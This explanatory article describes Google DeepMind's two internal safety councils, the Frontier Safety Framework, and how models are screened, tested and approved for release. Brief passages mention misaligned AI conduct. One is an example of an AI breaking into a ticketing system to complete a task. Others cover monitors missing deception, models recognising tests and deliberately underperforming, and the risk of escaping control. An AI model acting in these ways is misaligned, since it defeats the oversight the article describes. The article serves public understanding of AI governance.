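# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council

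## What the two councils are and what they oversee

Two internal councils review the safety of work at Google DeepMind, the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, which Alphabet owns. Google formed the laboratory in April 2023 by merging its Google Brain research team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The laboratory builds the Gemini models, which run in Google's search engine and many of its other products, so judging a model safe enough to release is also a commercial decision.

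The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is the general review group, co-chaired by two executives. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, it evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published statement of how it intends to develop AI. The AGI Safety Council (ASC), led by co-founder Shane Legg, has a narrower focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The ASC analyses the extreme risks such systems might bring and recommends safety measures.

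Little else about the councils is public. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, its protocols for severe risks from its most capable models, and only one names the councils. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February of that year, includes both among the bodies that approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. The first version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, names no deciding body. Versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) refer to an "appropriate governance function" without specifying who that is. A search for the councils' names found no charter, full list of members or minutes. One search cannot prove that none exists, but a charter meant for outside readers should be easy to find.

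### A model's path through the framework

Much of the subject depends on the framework's vocabulary, which is easiest to learn by following one model from training to release under version 3.1, the latest on the company's list. Somebody has to make a decision at several points in that process.

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes countermeasures. To define one, Google's staff work out the main ways a model could contribute to a severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. In version 3.1, for example, a model reaches the cyber CCL when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google has set other CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour,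 and for models that speed up or automate AI research. In two areas it has also set a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but not severe.

The first decision is whether to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside Google. For an updated version, staff must judge whether it has gained enough new ability to undermine the earlier reasons for calling its risk acceptable. If they think it hasn't, they don't have to repeat the assessment. Google may also skip the assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

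The assessment centres on early-warning evaluations, which test for the specific abilities that a dangerous use would require. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes such tests for one model measured against Google's cyber levels. The testers gave it capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, ranging from undergraduate problems to hard professional ones. They added eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and operational security, which roughly means avoiding detection. The model reached neither of the two cyber CCLs that applied to it, but it crossed the alert threshold for one of them.

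An alert threshold is set somewhat below a CCL. Crossing it means that a model might reach the CCL before the company's next full assessment, so the gap between the two works as a safety buffer. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind quantified this buffer. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning, using tests that a model would trigger before it came within that distance of a CCL. Version 3.1 contains no such intervals. It says only that the company may test more often, or adjust the threshold, if progress is fast enough to use up the buffer, so both steps are also a matter of judgement.

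Once a model crosses the alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if they need them, and draw up a response plan. Usually the plan consists of safeguards. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), published when Google introduced the framework, said that such a plan should take account of the balance of benefits and risks. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may instead adjust the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it could also be a convenient way to dismiss an accurate warning, so someone has to judge which is the case. Version 2.0 gave the councils their role at this stage, and under that version a plan could also put release or further development on hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold without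 reaching the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents.

The next judgement is whether the model has reached a CCL. Test scores inform this judgement but do not settle it, and Google DeepMind concedes in version 3.1 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If the model has reached a CCL, two kinds of safeguard apply. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who had them could remove any protections the company had trained in. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities, make the dangerous ability harder to exploit.

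Staff then assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case, in which they argue, in a form others can assess, that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The governance function reads these documents and decides, weighing how well the safeguards work, how wide the release will be, how often people have tried similar misuse before, and what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google considers that its own release adds little risk. Competent reviewers could weigh these factors differently and disagree about the same safety case.

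For misuse risks, this last check applies only to releases outside the company. Google may keep developing a model that has reached a cyber CCL and use it internally without that approval, although the security requirements still apply. For models that could automate AI research or escape human control, the check also covers high-risk internal uses. After release, any material change to the safety case goes back to the governance function.

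### Advising, approving, blocking and auditing

A council that "reviews" a model might advise on it, approve it, block it or audit it, and the word doesn't specify which. The differences are clearest when the council disagrees with the team whose work it is examining.

Google DeepMind's general descriptions of the councils mostly present them as advisory. Dragan and colleagues describe the ASC as "making recommendations on safety measures" and the RSC as "advising and partnering with research and product teams". Advice from senior people can carry great weight, and a council chaired by the chief operating officer is unlikely to be ignored. But a team that did ignore such advice would not be breaking any publicly known rule.

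Under Version 2.0, the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan, which sets out how to handle a worrying capability. "Approve" is the stronger word, because it means the work cannot go forward until the body agrees. The company listed the two councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of these bodies, joined by "and/or", so the wording would permit one of them to approve a plan without the others. Approving a response plan is different from approving a launch, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) assigns the approval of model releases to another group, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Whether members of either council sit on that forum is not public.

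The power to block is the power to stop something without being overruled or bypassed. A body whose approval is required does not necessarily have this power. It can cause delay by withholding consent, but it only slows things down if a more senior executive can overrule the refusal or the team can take its request to a friendlier committee. A power to block would also cover matters that nobody had submitted for approval, such as a model already on sale. Google DeepMind does not give either council this power by name in any of the four versions. An internal rule may do so, or long habit may have the same effect, but no public document confirms either.

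An audit takes place after a launch and checks whether people followed the rules, such as running the tests on time, writing the safety case before the launch, and doing what the response plan required. It is too late to stop that launch, but it can show that a team bypassed the approving body, which that body may be badly placed to notice. Under version 2.0 of the framework, the ASC was to review implementation periodically, which is roughly an audit. The ASC could also approve response plans, so it might have had to check the results of its own decisions, which financial auditors have rules against.

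### The available evidence

Nearly everything known about the councils comes from the company that runs them, in documents of quite different weight.

The main source for each council's leadership and task is Google DeepMind's own web pages, which the company can rewrite without notice. The pages are good evidence of the mandate the company is willing to state in public, but they don't show whether either council has ever used that mandate to change a project.

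Framework texts are more useful. They have dates, version numbers and fairly exact wording, so readers can compare versions to see what the company added or removed. But they record intentions. Google DeepMind reserves the right to revise its approach, and a rule that a governance function must accept a risk before release does not by itself show that one did so in a given case. Some outside analysts have checked the texts for gaps. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter Frontier Risk, judges the latest version favourably overall, but calls its new governance section "thin" and notes the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

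Reports on individual models come closest to a record of decisions. Google says the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) documents "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", but "we" could mean either council, the launch forum or a handful of executives. The later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages, with chapters on threat models, CCL assessments, independent outside testing and loss of control. Some of its headings state findings, including that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Outsiders can learn from such reports which tests the company ran and what it concluded, but they would learn of a council member's objection only if Google chose to mention it.

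Google's report to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, explains the framework in much the same words as version 2.0, so it confirms what the company was prepared to tell an official audience but adds little independent support. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, attributes a "Responsible AI Council" to the company. That name matches neither council, but the summary is machine-written and is marked as awaiting human review.

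Alphabet's securities filings have a legal force that web pages lack, because a listed company can face liability for misleading its investors. The filings cover the whole corporation and are the natural place to learn how Alphabet's board divides oversight of risk, but they are unlikely to describe the working committees of a single laboratory.

Journalists can uncover what the company has not disclosed. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the short document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, and that the company would not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators. News reports can also establish that a decision was made and when. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a story from the news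 agency AFP, reports that on 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. The story is good evidence that Google restricted the release, but attributing the restriction to the RSC or the ASC would require further evidence, such as minutes, a named official's account or a leak.

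## Who leads the councils and what each is charged with

According to the company, the Responsibility and Safety Council is older than Google DeepMind. Its review meetings date back to 2018 or earlier, about five years before DeepMind merged with Google Brain. For much of that time, the council seems to have had a different name and a different kind of member. The AGI Safety Council first appears in dated documents in 2024, and outsiders know much less about it.

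### From review committee to council

In 2022 DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee (IRC), which met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy professionals, according to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). They could suggest changing or slowing a line of research, or point out that a project needed outside advice. The committee also endorsed the release plan for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

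Thirteen months later, the company described its review body differently. The British government had asked AI companies to explain their safety practices before the summit it was hosting in November 2023. In its reply, which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy, Google DeepMind called the RSC "our dedicated internal governance body". It said the members were a rotating set of senior leaders, meant to represent various teams and functions, and that the council had been holding regular review meetings for more than five years.

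The RSC appears to be the IRC under a new name, though the company doesn't seem to have announced the change. If the RSC had been meeting for over five years by October 2023, it was already about four years old in September 2022, when DeepMind's own executives wrote about their review process and named only the IRC. Either two committees were reviewing the same projects, or one committee changed its name. The wording also favours a single committee. In 2022 the IRC's purpose was to help teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm". The company's current *Responsibility & Safety* page uses the same phrase for the RSC and adds the adjective "longstanding", so it seems to have been adapted from the old description.

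The change probably came between June and October 2023. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), based on an interview with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, appeared two months after the merger and still referred to "an internal review committee" with the same mix of professions. That isn't conclusive, since the journalist may have relied on the 2022 account, which the article follows closely, or may have preferred a generic phrase to an official name. The evidence for continuity between the two bodies is stronger than the evidence for the month of the change.

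The committee's standard changed at around the same time. DeepMind had presented the IRC as a way of putting its own Operating Principles into practice, whereas the RSC's task is to uphold Google's AI Principles. The two lists were similar. Google's version, as the company quoted it in October 2023, had seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and named four kinds of technology that Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind's list had the same four exclusions. But DeepMind maintained the Operating Principles itself and could rewrite them, while the AI Principles belong to Google as a whole, so the council now judges the laboratory's work against a text that the laboratory does not control.

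The move from rotating experts to rotating senior leaders could matter more. A specialist, such as a security expert, may quickly see how someone could abuse a system that looks harmless to its builders, but usually has to persuade somebody with a budget to act. Senior leaders can immediately assign their own teams to the problem. The company's descriptions are consistent with this difference. In 2022 the experts suggested changes, while in 2023 the RSC recommended whether a model's development or deployment should go ahead, and on what safety conditions. However, senior leaders have less time for detail and may also have their own deadlines to meet, which could make the council less independent.

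The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described members only by profession and the company's reply to the British government described them only by rank. A head of security engineering would fit both descriptions. Some of the specialist work may also have moved outside the council's meetings. By October 2023, a separate Responsible Development and Innovation team was helping to prepare written assessments of models that might pose risks, sometimes with outside experts, and the RSC used these to make its recommendations. Generalists can judge well from good assessments, but they then depend heavily on the people who write them.

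Members rotate, according to both descriptions. Rotation makes it harder for one faction to become entrenched, and it spreads experience of the reviews across the company. Because only the chairs' names are public, it also means outsiders can't tell who was on the council when it considered a particular model.

### Who holds the posts now

As of March 2026, the *Responsibility & Safety* page named Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the RSC. It named Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, as leader of the ASC. The title it gave Ibrahim was already out of date.

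Ibrahim was a manager with no formal background in AI when she became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018, after about two decades at Intel and later work in venture capital and at the online education company Coursera (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*). *Lila Ibrahim*, a short biography from the World Economic Forum, lists her responsibilities as chief operating officer as operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and people and culture. Ibrahim, one of the council's two chairs, therefore also ran the department that handled governance and ethics from day to day.

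Early in 2026 Ibrahim became chief AI readiness officer, a role in which she is "tasked with helping the world get ready for AI", according to Royle. Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, a career profile that is not very authoritative, dates the change to January. Royle's article is consistent with that date and confirms that Ibrahim was at the company in August, but it does not establish whether she still chairs the RSC.

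Ibrahim has more likely than not kept the chair, but this depends on whether it was tied to her old office or to her personally. If it was tied to the office, it is unclear who would have inherited it. Coverage of the company's leadership changes in August mentions no new chief operating officer. Simon Bouton, the chief experience officer, then oversaw operational staff but was planning to leave for a start-up, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times. There is some evidence that the chair was tied to Ibrahim personally. Her World Economic Forum biography lists chairing DeepMind's "cross-functional responsibility" work as part of her role on AI and society, which sounds much like her new job, and separately from the departments she ran. The March page is weak confirmation that she is still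 chair, because whoever maintains it had left her old title in place for about two months and could have overlooked a change of chair as well.

King's position is uncertain for another reason. She was senior director of responsibility in April 2025, when Dragan and colleagues named her as co-chair, and had become a vice president by March 2026. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about ninety people out of Google DeepMind in early September. The team would join the global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports objections that the team might lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

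King's title suggests that this was her team. If it was, and she moved with it, one of the RSC's chairs now works outside the laboratory whose projects the council reviews. This is an inference from her job title, and Google could have kept her in the laboratory or given the chair to somebody else. Google has clearly changed its mind about where such staff belong. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2026 plan moved responsibility staff in the opposite direction.

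Legg's post looks the most stable. He had the same title in September 2024, April 2025 and March 2026, and he is not among the many departures that The Straits Times listed in August or among those in Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. This is weak evidence that he still leads the ASC, but no evidence suggests otherwise.

The people around Legg have changed, however. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis was moving from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the laboratory. He was the lead author of the 2022 account of the Institutional Review Committee, so he at least knows the review system well. Hassabis now gives more of his time to AGI strategy, which is also the ASC's subject. How he and Legg divide that work is not public.

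### The AGI Safety Council's mandate

The earliest dated mention of the ASC found for this period is in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides from September 2024. Alexandra Belias, then Google DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, mentioned the council in one bullet point, with Legg as its leader, and did not present it as new. The council therefore existed by September 2024, but the slides do not show when it was created.

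A year earlier, in its October 2023 reply to the British government, the company sketched a scheme for sorting frontier models into risk categories, each with its own safeguards. A team that wanted to relax the safeguards on its model would have to submit it to an "expert committee", which would look at the test results and other evidence. The ASC may have grown out of that idea, but the resemblance is loose enough that it may equally have begun separately.

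According to Belias's slides and the *Responsibility & Safety* page, the ASC works with the RSC "to safeguard our processes, systems and research against extreme risks" from powerful future AGI systems. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues wrote that the ASC "analyzes AGI risk and best practices" and makes recommendations on safety measures.

The two descriptions fit together reasonably well if safeguarding is the aim and analysing and recommending are the means. Taken separately, they would give the council quite different jobs. A body responsible for keeping something safe would normally need some authority over the people who might endanger it. Analysing and recommending require only access to information and somebody willing to listen. The 2025 wording is more exact about what the council does, so it is the better guide to its ordinary powers.

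The older wording is more informative about scope because it covers "processes" and "research" as well as systems. On this reading, the ASC could recommend changes to how researchers handle an experiment, or advise against publishing a method, before there is a finished model to test and long before anyone proposes a product. It is not known whether the council has done either.

Neither wording defines an extreme risk. An article Legg wrote with Dragan, Rohin Shah and Four Flynn is the best available guide to what his council might consider. It divides the risks of AGI into four areas. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues a goal that people did not intend. The article's example is an AI asked to book cinema tickets that breaks into the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken.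 The other two areas are accidents and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. The accompanying technical paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It would be natural for the council to use the same scheme, but the article presents it as an approach to research, not as the council's agenda.

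There is also some doubt about when the mandate begins to apply. The older wording puts the danger "in the future", which could suggest that the council considers only systems not yet built and leaves today's Gemini models to the RSC. But in 2025 Dragan and colleagues wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years", and Nolan reports that Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that he believed it was close. Keeping the council away from current models makes less sense as AGI gets nearer. In February 2025, version 2.0 of the framework had already given the council a possible role in decisions about those models.

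Legg is the only publicly named member of the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind has not published how many other members there are, whether any come from outside the company, or how often they meet. The council also does not seem to have issued any report, recommendation or dissent under its own name.

### The research team with a similar name

The ASC is distinct from Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, which does research. Rohin Shah leads that team, according to *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, a profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

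The main difference is function. Researchers in this field develop and test technical methods, while a council decides what to advise based on their findings. The methods that Dragan and colleagues describe at Google DeepMind include amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge whether another system's answers are good; monitoring, in which one AI system watches another for actions that conflict with its developers' goals; and efforts to make a system's long-term planning understandable to people. Suppose the researchers learn that a monitor misses one attempted deception in ten. They can try to reduce that rate, but whether the company should keep relying on the monitor in the meantime is a question of acceptable risk, on which the ASC would presumably make a recommendation.

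Legg's council and Shah's team overlap more in people than in function. Legg and Shah wrote the April 2025 article with Dragan and Flynn, and the council probably relies on Shah's team for much of its evidence. It is not public whether Shah or any of his colleagues also sit on the council. Google DeepMind has published a large amount of research on AGI safety, and Legg's name on a paper is not enough reason to count it as the council's work.

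### How the councils divide the work

The table below compares what is public about the two councils.

| | Responsibility and Safety Council | AGI Safety Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chairs (as of March 2026) | Shane Legg (as of March 2026) |
| **Known members** | The co-chairs; other names not published (a rotating set of senior leaders, as of October 2023) | Legg; others not published |
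| **Subject** | Research, projects, models and collaborations | Extreme risks from AGI |
| **Standard applied** | Google's AI Principles | The AI Principles in joint work with the RSC; otherwise not published |
| **Kind of power** | Recommendations, including whether to proceed; possible approval of response plans under version 2.0 of the framework | Recommendations on safety measures; possible approval of response plans, and periodic review, under version 2.0 |
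| **Frequency of meetings** | "Regular"; interval not published (every two weeks for the IRC in 2022) | Not published |

The responsibilities of the RSC and the ASC overlap. A chatbot that gives worse answers to some groups of users is plainly a matter for the RSC, since avoiding unfair bias was one of the AI Principles' objectives and the problem is not an extreme risk. An AI agent that can run its own research programme with little supervision is harder to place. The RSC reviews it because it is a project, but the ASC also has an interest because it might be a step towards AGI. The company describes work of this kind, where the danger could be greatest, as a shared responsibility. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the two councils work closely together "to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations" against the AI Principles.

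The RSC, like Legg's council, looks for new dangers. In an article about its partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) said the RSC monitors emerging risk and reviews ethics and safety assessments. Emerging risk could easily include the early signs of extreme risk.

This overlap can be useful, because one council may catch what the other has missed. But each may also assume that the other is dealing with a problem. Organisations usually guard against this with rules about who sends a case to which committee, who decides when two committees disagree, and who keeps track of open questions. Google DeepMind has published no such rules for the councils.

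The Responsible AI Council belongs to Google as a whole, although AGORA's summary attributes it to the laboratory. According to the October 2023 reply, Google set up the council, which included senior executives, to assess "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. A difficult model could therefore have gone to senior leaders twice, once in the laboratory and once in the wider company.

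## How the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a model or project

Well before the council meets, staff decide whether a proposal needs a review. Google DeepMind gave its fullest public account of the process in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, an October 2023 reply to the British government. Its later technical reports add detail about the tests and describe the council's power in different words. The company has not published the file of any review, so outsiders can't check how closely a hurried launch follows the procedure.

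### Screening a proposal

In the 2023 account, when researchers propose to build or update a model, the Responsible Development and Innovation team works with them to find out whether it could pose ethical or safety risks. If it might, the two groups carry out an Ethics and Safety Assessment. The company describes no further step for models that seem harmless, so the council is presumably never told about them.

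This makes problems easy to miss during screening. An unnecessary referral takes some of the developers' time, but if a screener mistakenly clears a risky proposal, the council does not review it. An organisation can reduce this risk by having a second person check a sample of the cleared proposals. Google DeepMind has not said whether it does this, and it has not published its screening criteria.

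According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, the council reviews initial assessments of "novel model capabilities". This focus is a sensible use of senior people's time, but it could miss a model that becomes dangerous by getting steadily better at something familiar, such as writing code, without any single update looking novel.

### The Ethics and Safety Assessment

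The assessment is a standard document that staff revise as the model develops. It covers the model's specific risks and benefits, how each might come about, and what the developers intend to do about the risks. Many assessments draw on the company's own ethics and safety research, and some also draw on outside experts. For example, the company consulted outside experts before releasing the AlphaFold Database. Experts are especially useful for assessing harms that a test of one model can't measure well, such as the model's effects on a whole profession.

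The developers help write the assessment of their own model. They know the model best, and an assessment written without them would probably contain more mistakes. But they also want to build it, and they can influence which risks the assessment includes, how likely those risks sound, and how large the benefits look in comparison. The responsibility staff can push back, but this may be hard for someone who has spent months helping the developers solve a problem and must then write that the solution failed. The company has not explained who signs the final text or whether the council learns of disagreements among the writers.

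Another weakness is that the assessment covers intended safeguards. If the council recommends going ahead because the developers plan to add a filter, the quality of its advice depends on how well the filter they eventually build works.

It is also unclear who does this work now. Blueprint for Free Speech, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the ninety-person team Google planned to move to global affairs tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Those duties resemble parts of the assessment process, but the report did not identify the team as Responsible Development and Innovation. Some members asked to transfer to teams staying in the laboratory, but managers refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety". The process depends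 on the people who write the assessments working closely with developers. If they were among those moved, they would now have to do that from another division.

### Assurance evaluations

The council's other main evidence comes from tests. Developers test a model repeatedly throughout its training, adjusting it between tests to raise its scores. The Gemini team called this "hill-climbing" in its technical report on the first Gemini models. For these development evaluations, the team designs its own tests or uses academic benchmarks.

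Such tests help developers improve a model but can mislead people who have to judge it. Suppose developers train a model until it refuses all 500 sample requests for help with fraud. It would score perfectly on the test but might still help a fraudster who words the request differently.

Google runs assurance evaluations, which *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes as "arm's-length" testing. They use prompts the developers cannot see and take place before a decision about public release. According to the paper, this separation should reduce data contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. It should also reduce the risk that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target (Goodhart's law).

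A group outside the development team runs the tests, so the testers are kept separate as well as the prompts. According to Google's guidance for outside developers, which follows the Gemini technical report, only "high-level insights" go back into training. For instance, the developers might learn that the model handles medical questions badly, but not see the questions it got wrong. If they saw those questions, they could train the model on them, and the test would no longer show how it handles questions it wasn't trained on. Withholding the questions also gives the developers less information for fixing the fault.

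The basic arrangement was still in place in July 2025, when *Gemini 2.5* stressed that an outside group ran the assurance tests on held-out data. This separation does not ensure that results can be compared across models. Google's later model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro warned that the company had improved its automated safety tests and updated their prompts, so the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Updating the prompts is good practice because old ones gradually end up in training data. But showing whether a new model is safer than its predecessor requires results for both on the same version of the test.

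Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report covers a harder problem in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". A model might recognise that it is being tested and do worse to appear less capable than it is. Hiding the prompts from the developers doesn't protect against this, because the model itself would be gaming the test.

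Assurance staff also work for the company whose model they test. Outside testers partly address this. Google (2025) told the OECD that external groups, including a government body, designed their own methods for testing Gemini 1.5. Some worked on the tests full time and others one or two days a week. Their results went to the company's governance groups as well as the internal team, so the council may see evidence that Google's staff did not produce.

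Even with excellent tests, the council has to use judgement. In its 2023 reply, Google DeepMind acknowledged that deciding what score makes a model "safe enough" is "a normative decision". If a test shows that a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, people still have to decide whether that is acceptable, and their decision should depend on the harm. The company has not published any pass mark that the council applies to assurance results.

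### When the evidence arrives

Assurance evaluations usually take place at the end of a training run or at another major milestone. The council therefore has its best evidence when stopping would cost the company the most, because it has already paid for the training and may have planned a launch. Weidinger and colleagues discuss the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best after they have developed and deployed it, when it is harder to change.

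When the council looks at the Ethics and Safety Assessment earlier in a project, its members can suggest a different design while it is still easy to adopt. But they have to rely largely on predictions, and the model's abilities may turn out differently.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the evidence reached the council in time. After the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed its assurance evaluations beforehand. The six-page model card came weeks after the release, and Fortune reported that at least one AI governance expert called its information on safety testing "meager". The fuller technical report, with its paragraph on the council, followed in July. The delay does not contradict the spokesperson, since the company may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up, but people were already using the model while the public had to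 trust the company about the order of events.

### What the council does with the evidence

According to the 2023 reply, the council uses the assessment and test results at its meetings to recommend whether the work should go ahead and on what conditions. Meanwhile, the developers work with other teams on safeguards. Some reviews have prompted new safeguards, and the company gives its watermarking tool SynthID as an example.

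Weidinger and colleagues report that the council met before the first Gemini release to learn about the different assurance evaluations, so that its members could interpret the results when they came. This was sensible, because people who learn what a test can measure before they see the score are less likely to dismiss an unwelcome result. The meeting also suggests that the council relied on specialists, possibly the people who designed the tests, to explain the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence.

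The council can also ask for better evidence. Reviews of early multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text, found that the company lacked good ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. Researchers then adopted existing tests for image-to-text and video-to-text models and developed new ones. Weidinger and colleagues present this as an example of how the company's internal bodies steer safety research. Their April 2024 paper also names the AGI Safety Council, five months before Belias's slides from September.

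Research projects and collaborations are harder to review this way because there may be no finished model to test. The council would then have to rely mainly on the assessment and expert advice, so any bias in the assessment would matter more. The company's published accounts of the procedure mostly cover models, with little about how reviews of collaborations differ.

If the council recommends a release with conditions, somebody has to check that the developers meet them, but the company has not named anyone who must confirm this before launch. For example, the council might recommend releasing a model only after its developers reduce a certain kind of harmful answer. The developers could then report that they have done it, the assurance group could repeat its tests, or the council could review the case again. Any of these might happen, since staff update the assessment at several stages.

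Google said in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) that it was developing its launch systems to monitor progress on safeguards, and that reviews after launch look for remaining risks. Such a system could easily keep a list of the council's conditions, but Google did not say that it does. A review after launch would find a missed condition only once the model was in use.

### How strong a recommendation is

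The company has described the council's power over releases in several ways. In 2023 it wrote that the council "makes recommendations". The strongest wording is in *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator, which says the council reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". By April 2025, Google was telling the OECD that "RSC decisions inform releases". The table below compares these phrases with what the company has written about other people who decide on launches.

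| Date | Document | Who acts | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Google DeepMind's reply to the British government | The RSC | "makes recommendations" |
| August 2024 | *Imagen 3* | The RSC | reviews performance "to make release decisions" |
| February 2025 | Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* | "Executive reviewers" | assess the evidence "before making a launch decision" |
| April 2025 | Google's report to the OECD | The RSC | "decisions inform releases" |
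| July 2025 | *Gemini 2.5* | The RSC | "informs release decisions" |
| February 2026 | Google's *Progress Report* | The Launch Review forum | "approves model releases" |

The evidence is too thin to conclude that the council gained the power to decide in 2024 and then lost it. Different people wrote these documents for different readers, and researchers describing an image generator may not have chosen their verb as precisely as a lawyer would. The two descriptions from 2025 are also weaker confirmation of each other than they seem. Their sentences about the council's early reviews are almost identical, so both probably come from the same internal text.

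Neither "makes recommendations" nor "inform releases" establishes that the council has a veto. People who receive a recommendation can reject it. If the council's decisions inform a release, somebody else decides whether to release the model and may weigh the council's objection against a competitor's launch or a promise to customers. Even the wording in *Imagen 3* doesn't establish a veto, because a superior may still be able to reverse the council's decision.

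The council may have more power in practice than these verbs suggest. The Launch Review forum could treat a negative recommendation as final, or developers could withdraw a proposal when they expect one. In either case, the council would rarely need a formal veto. The published wording is also consistent with the forum treating the council's view as one opinion among many.

### The AI Principles as the standard of review

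The council is supposed to uphold Google's AI Principles, which Google rewrote in February 2025. Under the older version, Google would not build technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, or anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

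The revision dropped this list. In the *Responsible AI Progress Report* published that month, Google said the new principles centred on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It described their core as pursuing AI work whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

The first of the old exclusions already included a version of this test. It let Google go ahead with technology that carried a material risk of harm if Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three exclusions had no such exception, so the revision extended the weighing of benefits against risks to kinds of work that Google had previously ruled out.

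The change would make a considerable difference to a reviewer assessing, for example, a proposed system that selects targets for an armed drone. Under the old principles, a council member could object that the system's principal purpose was to help injure people, without estimating its benefits. Under the new ones, its supporters can argue that it would protect soldiers or reduce civilian deaths, and the objector has to show that the foreseeable risks are too great. The council could still recommend against the project, and the word "substantially" sets a demanding standard if members take it seriously. But they would have to win an argument about consequences, and the people proposing the project may have much better information about those.

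A reasonable argument for the change is that a fixed exclusion can rule out useful work along with harmful work, and a group of informed people may do better by judging each project individually. But such judgements are easier to sway under pressure than a fixed rule. A fixed rule is most useful when a project is very profitable or politically attractive, because that is when people find it easiest to persuade themselves that the benefits are large.

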